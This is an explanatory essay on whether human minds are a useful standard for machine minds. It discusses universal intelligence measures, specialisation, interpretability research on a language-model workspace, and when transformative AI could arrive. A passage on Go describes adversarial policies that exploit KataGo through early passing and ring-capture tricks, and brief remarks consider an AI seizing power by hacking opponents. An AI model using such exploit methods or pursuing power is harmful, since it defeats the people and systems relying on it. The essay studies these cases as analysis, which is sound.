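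## Whether the human mind is a useful guide to machine minds

Arguments about whether AGI has arrived usually take for granted that people are a sensible standard for machines. Critics of the human standard make three claims, each stronger than the last:

- Machines have a different profile of abilities from people.
- No single scale of intelligence can rank machines and people.
- Concepts from human psychology, such as memory, attention and deception, do not fit machines.

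Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next. For example, sprinters and shot-putters have different strengths, but the decathlon's scoring tables still rank them on one scale. Someone who thinks the tables are arbitrary can still agree that both athletes get tired.

Current models' uneven test scores already support the claim about abilities. The other two are harder to judge because they depend on how much machine minds could differ from human ones and how much the ones companies build do differ.

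### The space of possible minds

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, the philosopher Sloman (1984) argued that no single line separates things with minds from things without them. He wanted researchers to map the many kinds of mind, using what they had learned about animals and computers. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote, in a passage that Ball (2022) quotes in *The Book of Minds*. As *The Universe of Minds* (2014) explains, Sloman expected the space of possible minds to contain many gaps, where one design differs from its neighbours in kind and not just in degree.

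*The Space of Possible Minds*, by the AI researcher Shanahan (2018), describes a space that includes the animals on Earth, any extraterrestrial intelligence, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, drew the space as a sphere in a 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences. All of humanity fits into a tiny dot, because members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ too much. Around the dot is a region of minds that are cleverer than ours but still recognisably people, then a wider region of what such people might grow into. Most of the sphere is outside both regions. Yudkowsky compared having a word for "AI" to having a word for everything that isn't a duck.

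The diagram is a good reminder that "not human" covers many kinds of mind, but it isn't evidence about how strange real machines will be. Nobody has defined the distance between two minds, so the size of the dot reflects Yudkowsky's judgement rather than a measurement. Even if human-like minds occupied a tiny part of the space, companies do not choose designs from it at random.

*Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) distinguishes anthropomorphic bias, which is assuming that any AI will behave like a person, from anthropomorphic design, which is deliberately building a particular AI to share important features with the human mind. The variety of possible minds is a good argument against the bias, but it is much less informative about a machine that learned by imitating human writing.

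### How current machines differ from people

Some of the largest differences between people and machines hardly show up in test scores. A company can copy a trained AI model exactly, because the model is a file of numbers, called weights. Once the company has trained one model, it can run a second copy for little more than the cost of the computers, whereas each new surgeon needs years of training no matter how many surgeons a country already has.

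The copies can also work at the same time. Suppose a firm has 100,000 contracts to check and a lawyer can read ten a day. One lawyer would need 10,000 working days, or about 40 years. A thousand copies of a model working at the same speed would finish in ten days. But if the model tends to overlook a certain kind of clause, every copy will tend to overlook it, so a thousand copies are less safe than a thousand independent lawyers.

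Models also write much faster than people, but they are not faster at everything. GPT-5, for example, scored low on speed in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

People learn while they work, but most language models' weights don't change with use after training. A model that has answered a million complaints is therefore no better at answering them than it was at the start. The developer can train a new version on the records of those complaints, and every copy can then have the improvement at once, whereas a person has to teach colleagues what they have learned.

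Models have the advantage in short-term memory, and people in long-term memory. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that human working memory fades within seconds, while a model can retrieve what it computed at any earlier point in a text. But in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out that a conversation leaves no lasting change in a model's connections. By contrast, a person may forget the exact words of a meeting within hours but remember for years that a colleague lied in it.

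Dehaene and Naccache also stress that a language model has no body in a particular place, and so no bodily signals of pain or pleasure. They think that without a body or long-term memory, a model is unlikely to have any sense of being a continuous self.

Because of these differences, comparing one machine with one person is misleading. A model slightly worse than a good analyst might still do more analysis than the whole profession, because people can run as many copies of it as the available computers allow. A test that compares one model's answers with one person's does not measure this total output.

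### Whether one scale can rank people and machines

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding criticises the common picture of intelligence as a ladder. One version puts rats at 30, chimps at 60, the "village idiot" at 90, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100, with future AI hundreds of points higher. Chimps beat people at some tests of working memory, so even the order of these few species depends on the task. Vinding also argues that the power of individual brains, which the ladder ranks, explains only part of the difference between chimps and modern humans. Humans also accumulated knowledge and tools over thousands of years, because they could learn language, learn readily from one another and cooperate.

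People and current machines are each better at some tasks, so anyone who ranks them on such a ladder also has to decide how much each task counts and defend the choice.

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to choose weights without reference to people. Intelligence tests work well for humans, but Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, call them clearly inappropriate for a monkey or a new learning algorithm. In a longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

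Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives signals and responds with actions, including a program, an animal or a person at a keyboard.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, that sends the agent observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
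- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter give, as one example of an environment, a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if right. With fair coins the best strategy is always to guess one. A more capable agent would keep count, notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

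An example with invented numbers shows how the weights work. A simple environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and a harder one with 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. A versatile agent that earns 0.6 in the simple environment and nothing in the harder one gets 0.075. A specialist that earns 0.1 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the harder one gets only about 0.013. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has very low universal intelligence. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

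Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence does not compare agents with humans, and it makes no assumptions about an agent's senses, language or inner workings. People might not score well on it. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain specialises in processing information from human sense organs, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms would score higher. They say this is hard to know without experiments.

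Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest description of every environment would require knowing which candidate programs eventually produce an answer and which run forever, and no general method can determine this. There are also infinitely many environments to test. In practice, a tester could only estimate the score from a sample. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, is also uncomputable. It considers every environment consistent with what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

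The weights are not entirely neutral either, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter show that switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits, and they expect that number to be small for reasonable languages. But a ten-bit difference changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold, which could reverse the ranking of two agents.

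The preference for simple environments also needs a justification. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. They observe that intelligence tests reward its use. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Their measure is meant to do without the human standard, yet part of its support comes from what human tests count as a correct answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the definition.

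So a single scale is possible, but the choice of weights is debatable. Universal intelligence is also a poor guide to which machines will matter most. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, would presumably score about as badly as Deep Blue because it does one complicated thing, but its value to biologists does not depend on how it would do at the coin game.

### The argument that human intelligence is specialised

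Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is not general at all. They believe evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that people seem general to themselves only because they don't notice the tasks they can't do. Many animals, for example, navigate by echoes far better than people can.

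Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, since it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays much better. If the best that human adaptation can achieve is poor by an objective measure, they say, it makes little sense to treat human ability as the model of generality.

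Chess ratings give a more mixed picture. In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. Vinding gives ratings of about 300 for an early beginner, 2,882 for Carlsen at his best and an estimated 3,600 for the best possible machine. The gap of about 700 points means Carlsen would score about 1.5% against that machine, which supports Goldfeder and colleagues. But the gap between the beginner and Carlsen is more than three times as large. Vinding adds that computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion, and were using about a million times more computing power by the end. People are therefore bad at chess if judged by whether they would beat the best possible machine, but the best of them cover most of the rating distance between a beginner and perfect play.

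Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure progress towards SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills, rather than by testing it on a list of skills, because nobody can write a complete list.

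The emphasis on learning is valuable because current models retain little from use, but SAI still relies on a human standard. Its definition requires a system to be able to beat people at everything they can do, which is a higher bar than matching them. The paper's summary limits this to "anything important", and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are important or useful.

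Comparisons of learning speed also depend on whether practice time is added up across copies of a program. If a thousand copies of a driving program each practise in simulation for ten hours, the developer can report either ten hours of learning or 10,000 hours of practice. A teenager who learned to drive in 20 hours would be half as fast as the program by the first count and 500 times as fast by the second.

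### The reply from Hassabis and Musk

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already rejected LeCun's view in a December 2025 post, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the objection is that the human brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. On this view, a person with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable.

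Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two kinds of intelligence, arguing that people have neither. They say it is not obvious that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines. Even if brains are, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Each side relies on a standard that helps little in comparing minds. An old home computer with unlimited memory and time could carry out any computation, but nobody would call it a general intelligence. Hassabis's point therefore shows at most that no absolute barrier stops people from learning a given thing, not that they could learn it in a lifetime.

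Any physical system, including any future AI, can handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems, so failing to handle the rest can't be what makes people specialised. For example, ten yes-or-no clues can be combined in 1,024 ways, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules for answering a yes-or-no question from them, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules are patternless lists that nobody would ever need.

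The two sides still disagree about which problems should count. If "general" refers to every conceivable problem, LeCun's side is right and nothing anyone builds will be general. If it refers to problems that arise in the real world, Hassabis has the better case, since people have learned to fly aircraft and prove theorems, neither of which helped their distant ancestors survive. Both sides agree that people can learn a very wide range of things and that machines may come to do much that people can't.

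### What the "no free lunch" theorem shows

Goldfeder and colleagues also use mathematics to argue that truly general AI is impossible. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, and summarise it as meaning that no single method works best for every problem. More exactly, all methods of searching for a good solution do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely.

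Someone who has seen a lamp come on every evening for a year must predict whether it will come on during each of the next two evenings. There are four possible outcomes: on both evenings, on only the first, on only the second, or on neither. If all four are equally likely, every prediction gets one evening right on average, so the year of evidence doesn't improve the prediction.

In the real world the evidence is very useful, because lamps that have always come on usually keep doing so. The theorem applies only if regular and irregular worlds are equally likely. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments more weight, so one agent can be best on average, and AIXI is that agent by definition. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that no machine with finite resources could do well in every computable environment, but this follows from the limits on resources, without the theorem.

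They restate the point in terms of energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This assumes that the tasks have nothing in common, but a child who learns how to add two numbers can do an unlimited number of sums without learning each one separately.

Whether broad or specialised systems do better on the tasks that people care about is an empirical question. Goldfeder and colleagues have evidence for specialisation. AlphaFold made dramatic progress because its designers concentrated on one scientific problem. Training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them, though Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that it can also help when the tasks share a structure. They also cite models that send each query to a specialised part of the network, but such a model is still a single system that can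 do many things. The evidence supports their advice to build specialists for high-stakes work in science and medicine, but it doesn't show that a machine with human breadth is impossible.

### The case for comparing machines with people

People are the only known example of intelligence as broad as theirs. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that this is why the two best-known attempts to define AGI, one by Hendrycks and colleagues and the other Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, use people as their model. The human example proves that one physical system can hold conversations, plan a journey, learn a trade and repair a bicycle. It is weaker evidence about which of those abilities must go together, because one example can't show whether a feature is necessary or an accident of evolution.

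Developers also train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so the models are likely to represent distinctions people draw, such as the one between a promise and a threat. This makes them a very unusual sample of the possible minds in Yudkowsky's sphere. They can still differ from people, because text omits much of what people know, and a model that can continue the writing of millions of authors need not resemble any one of them.

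Jobs and institutions are designed around people, which is another reason to keep comparing machines with humans. Employers divide work into posts that one person can fill, professional bodies set exams for human candidates, and engineers design roads and tools for human eyes and hands. An employer who wants to know whether a machine can take over a post has to compare the machine with the people who do the work now. The result will be useful even if the machine works in a completely different way.

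The critics need the comparison too, since Morris and colleagues define jaggedness relative to people. If a language model were the baseline, people would be jagged, because they are much worse at remembering documents and much better at making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

These are good reasons to use people as a reference point, but they don't show that human level is a natural limit or that a machine that matches people in one respect will resemble them in others.

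### Whether psychological concepts fit machines

The claim that human psychology doesn't apply to machines starts from people's habit of anthropomorphism, or seeing human traits in things that aren't human. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls this a cognitive bias and observes that people are most prone to it when they don't know how a system works or when it does something unexpected. The paper gives the example of some moves by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The habit also influenced the field from the beginning, since a machine passes the Turing test by seeming human in conversation.

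*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against inferring a mind from good performance alone. It adds that rejecting claims of a human-like mind in current systems leaves open whether a machine could have a very different kind of mind. But such a mind would be hard to recognise, because behaviour that reveals thoughts and feelings in people might mean something else in a machine.

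One way to make progress is to look inside the machine for anything that does the job a psychological concept describes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic for "conscious access" in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Conscious access covers the information a person can report, keep in mind and reason with, but not the automatic processing that keeps them upright or parses their sentences. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and information becomes accessible when it enters a workspace that all of them can read.

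A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers representing the model's state. Gurnee and colleagues looked for patterns in those numbers that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated:

J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

Here h(ℓ, t) is the model's state at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h(final, t′) is its state at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the earlier state alters the later one. E averages this over positions and 1,000 text samples, which removes effects peculiar to one passage. Combining J(ℓ) with the step that turns the final state into words gives a pattern for each word in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of states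 that can be built from a few of these patterns.

They then tested what happened when they changed the patterns. In one experiment they asked Claude how many legs there are on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another experiment, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so several processes used the same pattern.

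Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. When they removed the most active J-space patterns, the model could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Anthropic reports that the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

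The experiments are good evidence that the model can report and flexibly use some of its internal information, and that it uses much more automatically. The researchers changed the patterns and observed the effects, so this conclusion doesn't depend on trusting the model's descriptions of itself. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer.

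It is less certain that this information forms a workspace like the one in the theory. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, find strong support for a set of specially accessible patterns but want more evidence that they belong to one unified system, since several unrelated mechanisms might make them accessible. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model reproduces the whole architecture. It has no clearly separate processors, and signals pass through its layers once, while the brain's signals circulate in loops. To continue a line of thought beyond the last layer, the model has to write text and read it back. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to single items in the model's vocabulary.

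The experiments also don't show that the model feels anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the workspace, think that explaining how a system uses information will eventually leave no separate question about experience, but many philosophers disagree.

Anthropic goes further and suggests that a mental workspace is a general solution that intelligent systems arrive at. The only evidence for this so far comes from humans and language models, and language models learned from text that humans wrote. The researchers were also looking for a similarity with people, so finding one is little evidence of how similar the rest of the model is. A comparable structure in an AI that had never trained on human language would be much better evidence that the solution is general.

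The findings count against rejecting psychological concepts entirely. "Conscious access", meaning that information is available for report and reasoning, describes something real in the model, although the match is partial. Other concepts may fit less well. The J-space consists almost entirely of words, while people also think in images and planned movements. The J-space is also present before developers train the model to act as an assistant, when Gurnee and colleagues find no consistent point of view that would correspond to a self. In people, the workspace and the sense of self almost always occur together. Researchers therefore have to test each concept separately.

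### When to compare machines with people

Comparing machines with humans works well for decisions about particular tasks. A hospital considering a model to transcribe consultations should give its typists and the model the same recordings, then compare their errors and costs. It doesn't need to know whether the model understands medicine as a doctor does.

The human mind is also a good source of ideas about what to look for inside a model, provided researchers test those ideas by intervening on it, as Gurnee and colleagues did. Nanda agrees that the workspace hypothesis seems to have made useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into results after the fact.

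The human mind is a misleading guide when someone uses a machine's success at one task to predict its success at another. Exams work for people partly because human abilities tend to go together. An examiner can assume that anyone who passes a medical exam can also count the people in a photograph, but a machine that passes the same exam needs a separate test of whether it can count them.

The human mind is also a poor guide to a machine's motives. *Mammalian Value Systems* points out that intelligence does not imply any particular goals, so an AI as capable as a person might have aims that are neither friendly nor hostile to people. Films in which machines want to enslave humanity wrongly give them human motives, and anyone who trusts a system because it sounds kind makes the same mistake. Training on human text makes some human behaviour patterns more likely, but developers have to check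 which ones a model has acquired.

How closely a machine matches people is a poor measure of how much it could change the world. A single score can obscure an ability far beyond any person's, and it doesn't reflect how many copies of the machine can run at once. A machine can also score much lower for lacking skills that the work doesn't require. A more useful way to judge whether AI could transform an industry is to list the tasks the industry depends on and find out which ones machines can do.

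## The argument that some human abilities are enough

Any given change in the world depends on a limited list of tasks, and a machine only has to do the tasks on that list. This is the basis of an argument that transformative AI could arrive before human-level AI:

1. AI could bring about a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution with only some of the human range of cognitive abilities.
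2. Machines reach the human level in different abilities at different times.
3. The abilities that the transformation needs could all be ready before the slowest of the others.
4. Therefore, transformative AI could arrive before human-level AI.

Human-level AI has to match people at everything, so it can't arrive until AI has the human ability that takes longest to develop. Transformative AI can arrive sooner if it doesn't need that ability. If it does, the two arrive together.

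The argument leaves out high costs and slow adoption, which could delay the transformation until after human-level AI arrives. The conclusion is only that transformative AI *could* come first. To show that it probably will, someone would have to say which abilities the transformation needs and when machines will have them.

### Which abilities each change requires

People often say "human-level AI" when they mean AI that can speed up research, seize power, transform the economy or deserve moral consideration. These are separate thresholds, and a machine could cross them at different times.

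Much of what people can do has nothing to do with research. People are especially good at recognising faces, for example, but a machine could be bad at this and still design good experiments. Matching people may also not be enough, because a machine exactly as able, fast and expensive as one researcher would speed up science about as much as hiring one more researcher. A dramatic acceleration would have to come from ways machines are already better than people, such as their breadth of knowledge or the low cost of copying them.

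An AI's lack of a human ability is reassuring only if the AI would need that ability to seize power. It would need to outwit its opponents, perhaps by breaking into their computer systems, but it wouldn't need to grieve or enjoy music. *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* adds that a dangerous AI would not have to be conscious.

It is not obvious how much work AI would have to be able to do to meet the economic threshold. If AI could do 80% of jobs but not the other 20%, or all office work but no physical work, the social disruption could be enormous. Whether output would also grow as it did after the industrial revolution depends partly on how much the work AI can't do slows down the rest.

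Moral status has the weakest connection to human-level ability. Most people think it is wrong to hurt a dog for no reason, although dogs can't read or do arithmetic. Better test scores don't show whether an AI can suffer. A model trained on human writing might describe pain convincingly whether or not it felt any.

These examples make it very plausible that no large change needs every human ability, but they don't show how many abilities such a change does need. Removing face recognition, grief and music from the list of required abilities may still leave nearly everything that is hard for machines.

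### Reaching a result without the human skills

A machine may need fewer human abilities than a person doing the same job, because it can use a different method. In substitution, a machine achieves a result without a skill people rely on, usually because it is far better at something else.

Strong chess players have a feel for which positions are promising, so they can ignore most of the possible moves. When Deep Blue beat the world champion, it very likely still had worse intuition about positions than the best grandmasters, but it made up for this by searching through a huge number of move sequences. Anyone who assumed that computers needed a grandmaster's intuition to win would have expected the victory to come later than it did.

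Go is a harder test of substitution. Players of this board game take turns placing stones and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any person. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with earlier, weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. The adversary could find out how KataGo would respond to any position, but it had no direct access to KataGo's weights.

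The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked when KataGo played without looking ahead. After Wang and colleagues blocked the trick, they trained another adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. It often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

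The new adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched so much that a move could take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the adversary is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from records of its games. Without help from a computer, they won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

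Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. A new version of the attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 program, even when KataGo searched heavily.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. A new attacker then won 81% of games against the final program at a moderate search setting, after using less than 5% as much computing power as the program's training.
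- They built a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's design was at fault. Ring attacks beat that program too.

Each successful ring attack differed slightly from the ones the program had trained against. The differences hardly matter to people, who can easily learn to defend against all of these attacks.

KataGo beats champions even though it doesn't reliably notice when a large group of stones is in danger. Before anyone found the trick that exposed this, most players would probably have said that nobody could beat champions without that skill. This is good evidence for substitution, because it shows that a skill that seems essential to a result may be unnecessary.

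But KataGo's substitute for the missing skill works only against opponents who play more or less normally. Its weights don't change between games, so it can keep losing in the same way, while a human professional would presumably catch on after a few defeats. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Even so, their results show that a system can be far better than people on average and still be less reliable than they are in some cases.

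How much this matters depends on who chooses the cases. Suppose a program misreads one contract clause in 10,000. A firm that checks 100,000 ordinary clauses will get about ten errors, which it may be able to tolerate. But a fraudster who learns which wording causes the error can put that wording in every contract. An AI that suggests new materials for a laboratory to test has no such opponent, and the laboratory can catch its mistakes. Success through substitution is therefore more likely to last in science than in policing, finance or war.

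### Many specialised services

A transformation probably needs many different abilities, but they don't all have to be in one machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposes that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each performing a limited task such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. Some services would coordinate others, and some would develop new services when no existing one was suitable. He calls the complete collection comprehensive AI services. In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he writes that "automated service development is general intelligence".

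Drexler compares AI systems to human organisations. A company can do things that none of its employees could do alone, because it divides the work among specialists. Chemists and accountants can also train at the same time, since neither group needs to know much of what the other is learning. Drexler expects the same advantages to apply to machines. His example is a translation system in which one component passes fragments of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. The networks' specialities emerged during training, without anyone assigning them.

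To match tasks with services, Drexler suggests describing both as lists of numbers, called vectors, so that similar items have similar vectors. A common measure of the similarity between two vectors a and b is:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers per vector, but this example uses two, one for language and one for vision. Suppose a request to translate a letter is (3, 1), a translation service is (4, 1) and a face-recognition service is (1, 5). The request has a similarity of almost 1 to the translation service and about 0.5 to the face-recognition service, so the system sends it to the translation service. If no service were similar enough, the system could send the request to a service that builds new ones.

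This method finds a service for a given task, but someone still has to decide which tasks a project requires. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argues that combining services to do something new is difficult and requires a broad understanding of the world. For example, someone coordinating the development of a medicine has to realise that a small change to the recipe may affect the safety trial, the factory and the patent. A machine that could do this for any project would already have much of the general ability that the services were supposed to replace.

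Ngo also doubts that all complex tasks can be split up. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went along. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them.

Drexler's report offers a partial answer to the problem of coordination. He points out that the knowledge needed to manage a set of tasks has only limited overlap with the knowledge needed to do them, so the manager of a chemical plant doesn't have to know as much chemistry as the chemists. But the manager must still judge whether the chemists' estimates are credible, notice when a plan is failing and settle disputes between departments, so coordination may require broad ability even if it requires little specialist knowledge.

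A better answer is that people can do the coordinating. The argument requires AI to bring about a transformation, but not to do so alone. Human managers would slow the work down, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AI limited to supporting people will be less efficient and less valuable than AI that acts on its own. Companies would therefore have a reason to automate the coordination as soon as they could. This might shorten the period in which people manage specialised machines, but a transformation could still begin during it.

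Language models have weakened Drexler's case for building general ability out of narrow parts. In 2019 he described generality as "a challenge, not a default" and found it hard to imagine one system generalising across the full range of human knowledge. A single model can now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Developers still adapt models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions, and Goldfeder and colleagues were still arguing for specialisation in 2026. The argument that transformative AI could arrive before human-level AI applies to both broad models and collections of narrow systems, since a broad model can also lack some human abilities.

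Ngo, despite his objections, is broadly sympathetic to the claim that AI services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman AGI exists. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because by superhuman AGI he means one system that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as any human, a much higher standard than matching a typical adult. Part of the gap he expects could therefore come after human-level AI arrives. If "human-level" can describe many systems together, a complete set of services would also qualify, so transformative AI would come first only if an incomplete set were enough to produce it.

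### How long the gap could be

Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, observed that if an AI's skills develop independently at different rates, it will be far better than people at many of them by the time it has them all. She wrote that a human-level AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people at arithmetic. In more recent tests, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, which also supports the premise that abilities arrive at different times.

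Different arrival times don't guarantee a long gap between transformative and human-level AI, however. Suppose there are ten abilities, and machines reach the human level in each at a random date in the next 20 years. Every date is equally likely, and progress in one ability says nothing about progress in another. On average, n such dates divide the 20 years into n + 1 equal intervals, so the average wait until all n abilities are ready is:

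20 × n / (n + 1) years

The table shows the result for transformations that need different numbers of abilities. All ten abilities are ready after 18.2 years on average, which is when human-level AI arrives.

| Abilities needed | Average wait until they are ready | Average gap before human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 years | 8.2 years |
| 3 | 15.0 years | 3.2 years |
| 6 | 17.1 years | 1.0 year |
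| 9 | 18.0 years | 0.2 years |
| 10 | 18.2 years | None |

If the transformation needs six of the ten abilities, it could begin, on average, only about a year before human-level AI. In 60% of cases there is no gap, because the last ability to arrive is one of the six. In the other 40%, the gap averages 2.6 years.

The result is very different if one ability arrives much later than the rest. Suppose machines won't be able to learn on the job as people do for another 40 years, while the other nine abilities arrive within 20 years as before. If the transformation doesn't need learning on the job, the last of the six abilities it needs still arrives after 17.1 years on average. Human-level AI takes 40 years, so the gap is about 23 years. If learning on the job is one of the six, both milestones take 40 years and there is no gap.

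The length of the gap therefore depends mostly on whether the transformation needs the slowest ability. There is no gap if it does, and a gap of roughly 23 years if it does not. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the ability is needed would calculate an average gap of about nine years, which is not close to either outcome.

A workaround can let the transformation begin before human-level AI arrives, even when the ability it replaces seems essential. If human-level AI takes 40 years, but after 25 years engineers find an adequate substitute for learning on the job, perhaps by giving the machine detailed records of its past work, the transformation can begin 15 years earlier. If the workaround fails on long projects, the transformation has to wait for human-level AI.

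The example unrealistically treats the abilities as independent. More computing power or a better training method can improve many of them at once, which brings their arrival dates closer together. A long gap is therefore less likely if all ten abilities improve together. But a gap can be more likely if only nine do and the transformation doesn't require the tenth.

### Whether the needed tasks require the full human range

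The most serious objection to the argument is that the tasks behind a transformation may require the full range of human abilities. A nurse and an engineer do very different jobs, but both rely on memory, attention, common sense and an understanding of what other people want. Ngo makes a similar point about Drexler's services, arguing that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. This makes the premise that some abilities are enough harder to believe than it would be if each task had its own separate skill. An AI that had to do engineering but not nursing would still need all of these faculties.

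The problem gets worse as a project involves more tasks. Suppose each task needs three of ten abilities, chosen at random. A single task has a 70% chance of not needing the ability AI is slowest to gain, but the chance that none of ten tasks needs it is less than 3% (0.7^10). Transforming an economy would involve far more than ten kinds of task, so at least one would almost certainly need that ability.

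One reply is that people could do those tasks while machines did everything else. Whether this would be enough depends on how much the human tasks slowed down the rest. Another reply is that people have often been wrong about which abilities a task requires. *Beyond the Turing Test* says that five years before GPT-4, almost anyone would have thought that doing very well in AP Biology, an exam for American school students, required substantial reasoning. GPT-4 apparently did it with shallow reasoning and enormous knowledge.

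Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives further examples. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, yet both models still seemed to lack something. This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that a task needs general intelligence.

But most of these examples are tests, and a test may leave out the hardest parts of the job. A lawyer also has to find out what a client hasn't mentioned, remember the case for months and decide when a settlement is better than a trial.

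The objection is therefore strong against a transformation that depends on automating most paid work, because that work as a whole uses almost every human ability. It is weaker against one that depends on a single technology, such as a very cheap source of energy, because developing it would involve fewer kinds of tasks and people could do the ones that machines couldn't.

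## The objection that missing abilities and slow adoption hold AI back

Critics of the argument that AI could transform the world with only some human abilities say that bottlenecks would keep it from doing so. A bottleneck is a step that limits the speed of the whole process because AI cannot do it, or cannot do it faster. When AI does most of a job and people do the rest, the human part soon takes up most of the time.

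Some bottlenecks exist because AI lacks an ability the work needs, and these disappear once AI gains it. Others come from laws, habits or the years a company takes to reorganise, and even human-level AI would not remove them.

### Amdahl's law

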